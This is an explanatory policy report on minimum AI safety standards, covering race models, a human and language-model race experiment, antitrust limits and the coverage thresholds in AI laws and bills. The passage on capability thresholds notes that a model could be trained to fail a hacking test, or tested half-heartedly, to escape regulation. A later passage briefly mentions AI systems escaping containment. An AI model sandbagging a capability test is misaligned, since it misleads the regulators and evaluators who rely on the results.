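Developers can also end up with equal safety measures without any rule. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each player decides how tightly to restrict a dangerous technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful in the contest that follows. The chance of a catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. A player with tighter restrictions gives up power without making anyone safer, so it loosens them to match. In equilibrium, all players have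 the same restrictions, even if some fear a catastrophe far more than others.

The level of precaution depends entirely on the player that most wants to win. Maximum recklessness is always one possible outcome, because nobody gains by being the only careful player. If a small advantage nearly decides the contest, maximum recklessness is the only possible outcome, even when every player values winning much less than it fears catastrophe. So a regulator learns very little from seeing that all developers take the same precautions. A standard improves safety only if it makes the most reckless developer more careful, and that developer may not be the largest.

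### More competitors, more money

The models differ on whether additional competitors make the race more dangerous. In Gan's model, the risk is 53% with two developers, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Each additional rival gives a developer one more company to take the prize from and leaves it responsible for a smaller share of the total danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more firms mean more risk. Its model divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms, and as the number of firms grows, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety.

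Polborn's earlier model gives the opposite result. The danger is greatest with two rivals if the players value winning less than they fear catastrophe. Only the loosest restrictions determine the risk in that model, so another equally careful player adds no danger. The extra player also makes a small advantage less likely to decide who wins, so players have less reason to loosen their restrictions. Which model fits depends on the kind of accident. Polborn's earlier assumption is reasonable if one badly secured system can cause the whole disaster and a second adds little. But if each developer runs separate risks, more developers mean more chances for something to go wrong.

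The effect of money is just as uncertain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always makes AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work, arrive sooner. The effect on risk reverses at a critical number of firms. Extra resources can leave room for safety as well as speed when there are few competitors, as Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), but they make the race more dangerous when there are many. Above the critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe caused by someone else would hurt them anyway.

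Jensen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the price of computing power. In their model, developers divide their spending between safety and performance. When the developers are alike, a higher price makes them safer if performance grows faster with spending than safety does, and less safe otherwise. A limit on computing power that covers all uses could therefore make developers less safe, whereas Gan's limit applies only to capability research.

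They are much more optimistic than Gan about paying for safety, because developers in their model can buy it directly, in any quantity, while Gan's researchers have to accumulate knowledge month by month. A large enough subsidy for safety spending can therefore make the probability of disaster in their model as low as anyone likes. Each description fits some kinds of safety work. A company can buy a filter for dangerous requests and switch it on the same week, so subsidies or minimum spending rules suit that kind of work. No company can yet buy a reliable method for controlling AI that is far more capable than people, and if researchers need several years to find one, a spending rule will not give them that time.

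The models also differ on whether rivals slow down when one developer does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to if the developer makes a credible commitment to slow down. In Polborn's earlier model, one company's restraint achieves nothing while others stay reckless. In Gan's model, when one of three developers slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer keeps without winning, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so rivals do not react to a small change.

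### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race of this kind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company competing against one other participant's company. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

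The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the points. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development in any round could suffer a setback and lose everything, a risk that losers didn't face. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

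Over nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose safe development would tie and earn 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe development would earn about 7 on average with a maximum of 90%, but 61 with a maximum of 10%, slightly more than the safe pair. Participants' choices hardly followed these payoffs. They chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the 10% group and about 56% of the time in both other groups.

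Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's attitude to risk would influence how often they chose unsafe development. Neither prediction came true. They added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference between the 10% group and the others was no longer statistically significant.

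They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. The odds that a participant chose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. This fits the worry that if one developer is careless, others will become careless too.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to take risks, is weaker. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, those who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just played unsafely against a safe opponent, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those ahead were more likely to keep playing unsafely. The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed,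 so another experiment should confirm them before anyone bases a policy on them.

### The same race with language models

Fernández Domingos and Han also had language models play the game, in work with a larger team reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026). In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices among seven models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human figure, at 54%, but its choices followed different patterns. People used all eleven common sequences of play that the researchers identified, while most of the models kept to a few.

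Falling behind had no consistent effect on the models either. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the researchers told it to play an executive who liked risk, it chose unsafe development more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

Some models may not have understood the game. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. This was only one model, and it is much weaker than current ones. Still, a model that chooses "safe" without being able to follow the race may just be reacting to the word. These results are weak evidence of how people would behave, and even weaker evidence of how companies would.

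The human experiment also differs greatly from the AI industry. Its participants were anonymous strangers who played for about 20 minutes and could not talk to each other. AI companies have boards, lawyers, customers and reputations, and they can negotiate. They also put outsiders at risk, while a setback in the game hurt only the winner who suffered it.

Both players in a pair always faced the same costs, and many still chose the faster option. Equal costs are therefore not enough to stop people from racing, at least in this game. But no group played with unequal costs, so the experiment cannot show whether equalizing them helps. It also didn't test a speed limit. Researchers could compare the two policies more directly by giving one group a compulsory safety cost, another a maximum number of steps per round, and a third group neither.

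## Setting how high a minimum standard is and whom it binds

The safety requirement in Gan's model sets how much computing power developers use for safety. Lawmakers can also require developers to follow a procedure, reach a tested result, or only disclose what they do. Each kind of rule removes a different part of a careful developer's disadvantage.

### Procedures, results and disclosure

A procedure rule requires developers to take specific steps, such as testing each model for dangerous abilities or hiring an outside auditor. A result rule requires them to achieve a specific outcome, such as a model that refuses 99% of a fixed set of requests for help with building weapons. A disclosure rule only requires them to publish their methods and findings.

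In the example of the three developers, A spends $500 million a year on a full safety programme and B spends nothing. The table shows how several rules would change A's disadvantage against B, assuming that a disclosure report costs $5 million a year.

| Rule for both developers | A pays | B pays | A's disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $0 | $500 million |
| Publish a yearly safety report | $505 million | $5 million | $500 million |
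| Build tests, employ safety staff and pay for audits | $500 million | $80 million | $420 million |
| Run the full programme | $500 million | $500 million | $0 |

The report costs both companies the same, so it helps A only if customers or investors punish B for what they read. The procedure rule helps a little, but it leaves out request screening, which is the expensive part. Only the uniform floor set at the level of A's programme removes the whole $500 million cost difference.

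A result rule could leave the two companies with different costs. If B finds a way to pass the same test for $300 million, A is at a $200 million disadvantage until it copies the method. The public loses nothing, and A has a reason to look for cheaper methods too. A procedure rule equalizes spending more reliably, but two companies can spend the same amount on audits and get very different safety from them.

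Rules that require a particular result need a test that measures the danger. A regulator can count how many dangerous requests a model refuses, but no test can yet show that a highly capable model will stay under its developer's control. For that risk, lawmakers have to rely mostly on rules about procedures. California's SB 53 requires even less. Qi (2026) points out in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* that it requires disclosure but no testing of quality. Qi treats the EU's AI Act as a true quality standard because it makes developers of the largest models run adversarial tests. But requiring a test only regulates procedure unless the law also sets a pass mark.

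Equalizing costs does not settle how high the floor should be. If the law required a programme costing $700 million, A and B would both pay $700 million and A's disadvantage would again be zero. Any floor at or above A's present level would remove the disadvantage. To choose among them, a regulator has to compare the extra cost with the extra harm prevented. Raising the floor from $500 million to $700 million costs A and B a combined $400 million a year, so it is worth doing if it prevents more than $400 million a year in expected damage.

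### What economists know about quality floors

*Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (Leland, 1979) studies markets in which buyers can't judge quality before they pay. Suppose careful work is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $80 to supply, while careless work is worth $40 and costs $20. If half of the sellers are careless and buyers can't tell which, buyers will offer $70. Careful sellers would lose $10 on every sale, so they leave, and the price drops to $40. A minimum standard that bans careless work brings the careful sellers back into the market.

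A minimum standard also stops people from buying a cheaper, lower-quality version that they were happy with. In Leland's analysis, a standard is most likely to do good when buyers care a lot about quality, keep buying as the price rises, and place little value on poor quality, and when quality is cheap to improve. Leland also found that an industry allowed to set its own standard may set it too high or too low, though too high is more likely.

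Uri Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) models a market in which buyers can see quality and two firms choose different levels of it to limit price competition. A minimum standard forces the lower-quality firm to improve, which makes the products more similar and increases price competition. The higher-quality firm then improves its own product to set it apart, but not enough to restore the original gap. Buyers get better products at lower prices relative to quality.

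A mild minimum standard helps the worse firm and hurts the better one. If the standard is too high, the worse firm can't earn back the fixed cost of meeting it and leaves the market, which gives the better firm a monopoly. A market leader therefore has reason to oppose a mild standard and welcome a very high one.

Ronnen's result depends on firms competing on price. Tommaso Valletti showed in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (2000) that a minimum quality standard reduces total welfare if firms compete by choosing how much to sell. AI companies that have to turn away subscribers because they lack computing power may be closer to Valletti's case.

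Both theories are about quality that buyers want, but much AI safety work protects other people. Few customers will pay more for a model because it refuses to help a stranger attack a power grid. A minimum standard for this kind of safety raises costs without raising what customers will pay, so it is more likely than a minimum standard for reliability to drive firms out of the market. It can still be worth having because the people it protects are outside the market, so falling sales would not show that the regulator had made a mistake.

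### A general developer and a specialist

Hospitals, law firms and banks often use AI that one company built for general purposes and another adapted to their field. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines which of the two companies a minimum safety standard should bind. In the paper's model, a general developer, G, builds the AI first, and a specialist, D, adapts it and takes it to market. Both can invest in performance and in safety. A simpler version, in which they invest only in safety, shows how the model works.

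Let b₀ be the level of safety that G builds and b the final level after D's work. The product earns revenue equal to b, which the two split equally. G pays b₀² and D pays (b − b₀)², so for each of them, every added unit of safety costs more than the one before.

With no rule, D receives half of the revenue from any safety it adds, so it stops at 0.25, beyond which adding more would cost it more than it receives. G knows this and stops at 0.25 for the same reason. The product's total safety is 0.50, and each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 on safety and nets 0.1875.

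Now suppose the law requires D to reach 0.45, which is less than the 0.50 it already reaches. Because D can't sell anything below 0.45, G can now leave the whole investment to D. G collects half of the revenue, 0.225, at no cost. D pays 0.2025 and keeps only 0.0225, which is still better than giving up. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.45, an effect that Laufer and colleagues call backfiring.

| Floor on G | Floor on D | G builds | D adds | Final safety | G nets | D nets |
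|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.30 | None | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.2125 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this version, every floor on D alone between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. Below 0.375, G earns more by investing normally (0.1875) than it would from half of the revenue. Above 0.50, D would lose money if it did all the work, so G does just enough to keep D in business. A floor of 0.60 on D alone raises safety, but G takes all the profit.

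Minimum safety standards of 0.30 for G and 0.60 for D raise safety to 0.60 and leave both companies better off. Without a rule, each company ignores the half of the revenue from its safety work that goes to the other. Both would gain by promising to do more, but G knows that D would break its promise once G had invested, unless the law made the promise binding. The two companies together do best with minimums of 0.50 for G and 1.00 for D. If the required safety level is above 2.00, no division of the work covers its cost and nobody builds the product.

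Laufer and colleagues prove that the full model behaves similarly. Whenever the companies would invest in both safety and performance without a rule, some weak floor on the specialist alone backfires. Such a floor has to be at or below the level of safety they would have reached anyway. A floor on the general developer alone never backfires. Some pair of floors makes both companies better off, as long as safety work doesn't change the cost of performance too much in either direction. Letting the companies bargain over how to split the revenue does not prevent backfiring.

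These proofs show that harmful floors exist, but not how common or damaging they are. In the version above, the worst of them cuts safety by about a quarter. The model also assumes that customers pay for safety. If they didn't, the companies would build none without a rule, so a weak floor couldn't reduce safety, and any floor would only add to their costs. The model also lets D only add to G's safety, while real specialists sometimes remove safeguards when they retrain an AI model, especially one with open weights.

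The proofs cover one general developer, G, and one specialist, so G has no rival and there is no competitive penalty. The model therefore can't be used to predict whether the floor would slow a race between A and B, but it is useful for deciding whom to bind. It implies that a law covering only hospitals and banks that use AI could let A and B do less on safety. A floor on the general developers avoids this, and a second, higher floor on specialists adds to its effect.

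### A safety tax beside a standard

Governments could instead tax unsafe releases and let each developer decide how to respond. Qi compares such a tax with a minimum standard. Two identical firms each choose when to release a model, which becomes better and less harmful the longer the firm works on it. The first to release takes 70% of the market in Qi's main example, and the two share it equally if they release together.

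With no rule, both firms release their models at about 32% of the best possible quality because neither wants to be second. Society would do best if they waited for 93%. A tax based on the harm makes them wait until quality is a little over half of the best possible, which closes 54% of the gap in welfare. The tax can't close the rest because a firm that releases a moment before its rival gains a fifth of the market, while its model, and so its tax, is almost the same. A minimum standard of 93% prevents this early release because neither firm may sell anything worse.

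In Qi's model, a standard alone reaches the best outcome and a tax adds nothing, although Qi says in the introduction that only the two together can reach it. A tax would be more useful in practice, where a regulator may set the standard too low. Developers then have no legal reason to exceed the standard, and a tax on the remaining harm would give them one.

The 54% figure is probably too low. Qi's formula multiplies the tax by each firm's market share, so a firm with half of the market pays for only half of the harm its release causes. By Qi's equations, charging each firm for all of the harm it causes would close between 60% and 70% of the gap, so the tax would still not be enough on its own.

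There is a bigger mistake in what Qi calls the paper's most striking result, that compulsory waiting periods make AI less safe. Qi argues that if firms must stop improving a model once they submit it for review, they will submit it earlier and release something worse. But a waiting period reduces the value of every possible submission date by the same proportion, so it gives neither firm a reason to hurry. Qi's own equations imply that both firms would submit their models on the dates they would otherwise have released them, and the public would get the same models later. A waiting period improves a model only if developers may fix problems during it.

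The finding in favour of standards also rests on generous assumptions. The regulator in the model can measure quality with a single number and knows the right value. The model also assumes that more development always makes an AI system less harmful, whereas in Gan's model the danger grows as AI becomes more capable. A minimum standard for general quality could therefore make matters worse if a developer spends an extra year making its system more powerful. The standard has to apply to safety itself, which is harder to measure.

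### Who writes the standard

A government can bind every developer within its reach, including unwilling ones, but it may be slow. Qi notes repeated delays at the European bodies writing technical standards for the AI Act. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), from the newsletter The Monopoly Problem, the legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp argues that legislation is too political and can't keep up with a fast-changing technology.

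Hovenkamp prefers standards bodies, of which the United States has about 600. Some include government members as well as companies. The National Fire Protection Association, for instance, writes safety codes that help local governments set their building rules. A standards body can control only its own members until a government adopts its standard, though insurers sometimes refuse to cover products that don't meet the standard.

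In September 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called for industry-led safety standards, developed alongside government oversight, to avoid a competitive "race to the bottom" (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). Developers have a reasonable case for leading, because their engineers know the systems best and practice changes within months. But they also know which requirements would cost them least. Developer A would support a standard that required its own $500 million programme, since that would add nothing to its costs, while Developer B would argue for the yearly report.

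Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further and are planning a body of their own. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the talks were prompted by a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that by late September the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight.

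According to 李佳's summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. The White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Meta and many open-weight developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry fear that the body will become a barrier to new competitors.

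The comparison with FINRA leaves out that its authority comes from government. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and a government agency approves its rules. A voluntary body has no such backing. If A joins and B stays out, A's disadvantage is still $500 million. Such a body could draft a good minimum standard, but a government would have to make it binding.

### Antitrust law and agreements on safety

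Competitors that agree on safety terms also risk breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, such as price fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that a joint promise to pause development when a model proves dangerous could count as a limit on output, a practice the Act was meant to stop.

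Rivals therefore take less legal risk when they agree on how to test a model than when they agree on when to release it. Hovenkamp expects courts to reject a bare agreement to restrain innovation, because companies would choose the most profitable pace. Courts judge genuine standards bodies under the rule of reason, and those bodies usually win. One court upheld a private body's construction standards for commercial refrigerators, which gave manufacturers clear requirements in advance and states criteria for their own rules.

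Standards bodies lose in court when members use them against a rival. Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring once organized votes within the National Fire Protection Association to keep out plastic pipes, regardless of how good those pipes were, and the Supreme Court allowed an antitrust case against the steel pipe makers. Developers that keep their models private could act similarly against open-weight rivals, for example by requiring every developer to be able to withdraw a released model, which is impossible once people have downloaded it.

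On 18 September 2026, four paying users filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI down (TechSpot, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*). Their evidence includes a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Public statements that companies should slow down are weak evidence of an agreement between them, but the suit could still make companies more cautious about talking to each other.

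AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Most of the antitrust experts who answered a poll for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One expert said that a Supreme Court ruling on professional engineers arguably stops courts from ever accepting less competition in exchange for safety. If so, even a sincere and useful agreement to slow down could be illegal.

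Felstead suggests narrower changes. Congress could protect output limits that respond to a specific danger, as long as they are temporary and open to review. The antitrust agencies could also restore and update the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, or approve individual plans in advance.

A standard written into law avoids most of this antitrust risk. Companies can legally lobby for regulation together, and obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that even the subscribers suing the four companies say they do not object to the companies asking the government for rules. A can therefore ask Congress to make B wait for a safety test before each release, but takes a serious legal risk if it privately arranges the same thing with B.

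## Deciding which developers a standard covers: the rules in force and the bills

When a developer spends more on safety than its rivals, a minimum standard removes its cost disadvantage only against the rivals that the law covers. Lawmakers usually decide which developers to cover by the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue or spending, or what the model can do. All of these criteria leave out some developers, which keep their cost advantage.

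### Training compute

Lawmakers measure training compute in operations, meaning individual additions and multiplications. The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties mainly for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, while the laws in California, New York and Illinois start at 10²⁶. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach 10²⁶. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $140 million, and reaching the EU threshold would cost roughly $14 million.

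A developer knows roughly how much computing a model will take before training starts, so it can tell in advance whether the law will apply. Regulators can check the figure against records of chips and electricity, and nobody has to agree on a test of danger. But a fixed threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 will take only 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2029, well below the American threshold.

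The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It would require the Commerce Department to review the threshold at least every two years and take better algorithms into account, but the department could only raise it. Raising the threshold would help if harmless models started to exceed it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

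Developers can also save computing through distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. The preamble to the EU's Act counts the computing used to generate such training data, but the definition in the FRONTIER Act mentions only the original training run and later modifications. The FRONTIER Act does address distillation elsewhere, because an emergency order suspending a model would also apply to models later trained largely on that model's outputs.

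A company that adapts another developer's model usually uses far less computing power than the original developer did. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, it takes on a model developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original amount. Compute thresholds therefore apply mostly to general developers and leave the specialists who adapt their models to other laws. In Laufer and colleagues' theoretical model, regulating general developers is safer than regulating specialists.

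### Revenue and spending

A revenue threshold protects small companies from fixed costs. The table applies a $500 million annual threshold to the full safety programme in the example.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $20 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Cost with no threshold | $500 million | $500 million | $108 million |
| Cost with the threshold | $500 million | $500 million | $0 |
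| Burden with the threshold | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% |

A and B are on equal terms, while C escapes a burden of 27%. C now has a small cost advantage over both, which matters little while it has few customers. But the risk to the public could still be large, because a company with $400 million in revenue and generous investors can build a model as dangerous as A's.

The threshold also gives C a reason to stay small. If its revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million, its safety costs jump from nothing to $110 million. If C keeps half of each extra dollar of sales after paying for computing, it would have to reach about $730 million in revenue before it earned more than it did just below the threshold. C might prefer to delay a product or let a partner sell it.

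A company couldn't stay below the revenue threshold by splitting in two, because California's law and the FRONTIER Act both add up the revenue of companies under common control. Neither counts the revenue of a partner or minority investor outside that group, however much it earns from the model.

Research laboratories with no products are a bigger gap, because they may have billions of dollars to spend and no revenue. The FRONTIER Act measures spending on AI development as well as revenue, but a developer enters its upper tiers only if it passes both tests. A laboratory that spent $5 billion a year and sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier.

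### Capability

A rule can instead cover any model that reaches a certain level of ability, for instance in finding software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon. Such a rule would cover efficient models that a compute threshold misses. The EU's AI Act partly allows this. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations if its abilities or reach match those of the most advanced models, and a developer whose model exceeds that threshold can argue that it should not be included.

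The drawback is that somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law applies. If C had to build the example's full set of tests to prove it was exempt, it would pay $40 million a year, or 10% of its revenue. It would pay much less if it could use a free set.

Developers can also adjust a model to score below a test's threshold. On Moonshot's hacking test, a threshold of 85% would have covered the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained on cyberattack material, which scored 90.5%, but not the released version, which scored 81%. Exempting the released version would be reasonable if it really is less dangerous, but a developer could also get a low score by training its model to fail the test or by testing it half-heartedly. A hacking test also doesn't measure whether an exempted model could help someone make biological weapons.

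These weaknesses suggest using compute to decide which developers must run the tests, and the test results to decide which must add safeguards. Developers of small models would then pay nothing, and developers of large but harmless models would pay only for testing. Regulators would still need the power to require tests of an unusually capable small model.

### The laws already passed

Four laws now cover the most advanced general-purpose models, which the American laws call frontier models.

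| Law | Who has the main duties | Main duties | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or of models the Commission designates | Test models, reduce severe risks, secure model files, report incidents | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers with models above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents and the risks of internal use | January 2026 |
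| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Similar to California, plus filing details of ownership | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | Similar to New York, plus an outside audit | Enacted in 2026 |

The EU's law also places lighter duties on nearly all developers of general-purpose models, such as writing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. None of these duties apply to a rival that doesn't offer its models in the EU.

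A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses the code must still obey the Act, but it can try to satisfy the Commission by other, perhaps cheaper, means. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two of them can follow the code and still spend very different amounts on safety.

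The three American laws are very similar, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The revenue test decides only who has the main duties. A company below the revenue threshold whose model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train must still publish a short report when it releases the model, and must tell the state about serious incidents. C would therefore have small compliance costs under these laws. A developer whose models all fall below 10²⁶ operations would have none, whatever its revenue.

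### The bills in Congress

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The proposals still matter because their sponsors can reintroduce them and have been rewriting them quickly.

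In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have brought most of the duties in the state laws into federal law. FPF found that its coverage differed in one important way, since even the basic duties applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

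On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, as H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Trahan among the bill's five original cosponsors. The bill dropped the draft's revenue minimum for basic duties and sorted developers into three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one below. It counts revenue and spending over the previous three years.

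| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | A, B and C |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, pay for a yearly audit | A, B and C |
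| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed outside assessor, which reports at least every six months | A and B |

The last column assumes that all three have trained a large enough model. It also assumes that A and B each spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, and that C spends most of its $1 billion a year on AI development. C would be exempt from California's main duties but not from those in the middle tier. If the middle tier cost C $10 million a year, its burden would be 2.5%, the same as A's in the full programme. Such tiers can reduce both the burden on small companies and the jump in cost at the threshold.

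The duty to report on each new model would apply from enactment, but most other duties would start later. Large developers would have a year from enactment to publish their frameworks. Outside assessments would begin no more than a year after the government licensed the first assessor able to take on a client.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked on 16 October. It would also require outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk, but the evaluators would not need a licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft puts the company's business interests ahead of safety. The Commerce Department could stop a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgment. The department could never set standards for what counts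 as a safe model. However, Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI systems that escape containment or automate AI research.

Three newer proposals appeared in November and early December. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Obernolte has not formally joined her on it. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act, and two Democrats and a Republican in the House have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

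### Which proposals set a safety level

The state laws and most of the federal proposals let each developer set its own level of safety, so A would keep most of its $500 million disadvantage against B.

The duty to follow one's own framework can even put more pressure on the careful company. If A promises its full $500 million programme and B promises very little, the law requires far more of A than of B. A can still weaken its framework, but under the July bill it would have to publish a justification within 30 days. The publicity might discourage A from cutting back, but it would not make B spend more.

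The July bill contains two possible routes to a common level. Under the first, the Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. It could use this power to demand particular safeguards, though a developer could object that the bill only requires developers to describe risk thresholds they choose themselves.

The outside assessors could also impose a common level, since they would judge whether the largest developers had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines an acceptable level as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion and expected catastrophic harm of $40 billion would pass, even if a $10 million precaution could halve the harm. A developer that failed would have to tell the assessor and the government what it intended to do. But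 the House bill sets fines only for refusing an assessment, withholding information or failing to report, not for falling short of the acceptable level. The government could force a change only by issuing an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk.

Supporters see an advantage in leaving the details to assessors. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that rules fixed in law can't keep up with the technology, and that competing verifiers could. Assessors may well adapt faster than Congress, but the companies' costs stay unequal if one assessor accepts a $300 million programme from B while another demands $500 million from A.

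A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for binding federal standards in a letter on 16 September, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). The coalition wrote that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety".

The revised FRONTIER Act still has no binding safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. OpenAI openly supported licensing around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, but the idea later lost support in Washington, according to CSIS. In September, Schiff (2026) called for legislation requiring independent monitors at all AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Approval would equalize safety effort if the regulator held every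 model to the same standard. If it negotiated with each company separately, one company could still face higher safety costs than another.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, including the developer's staff. B would therefore have to match A's results, though not necessarily its spending.

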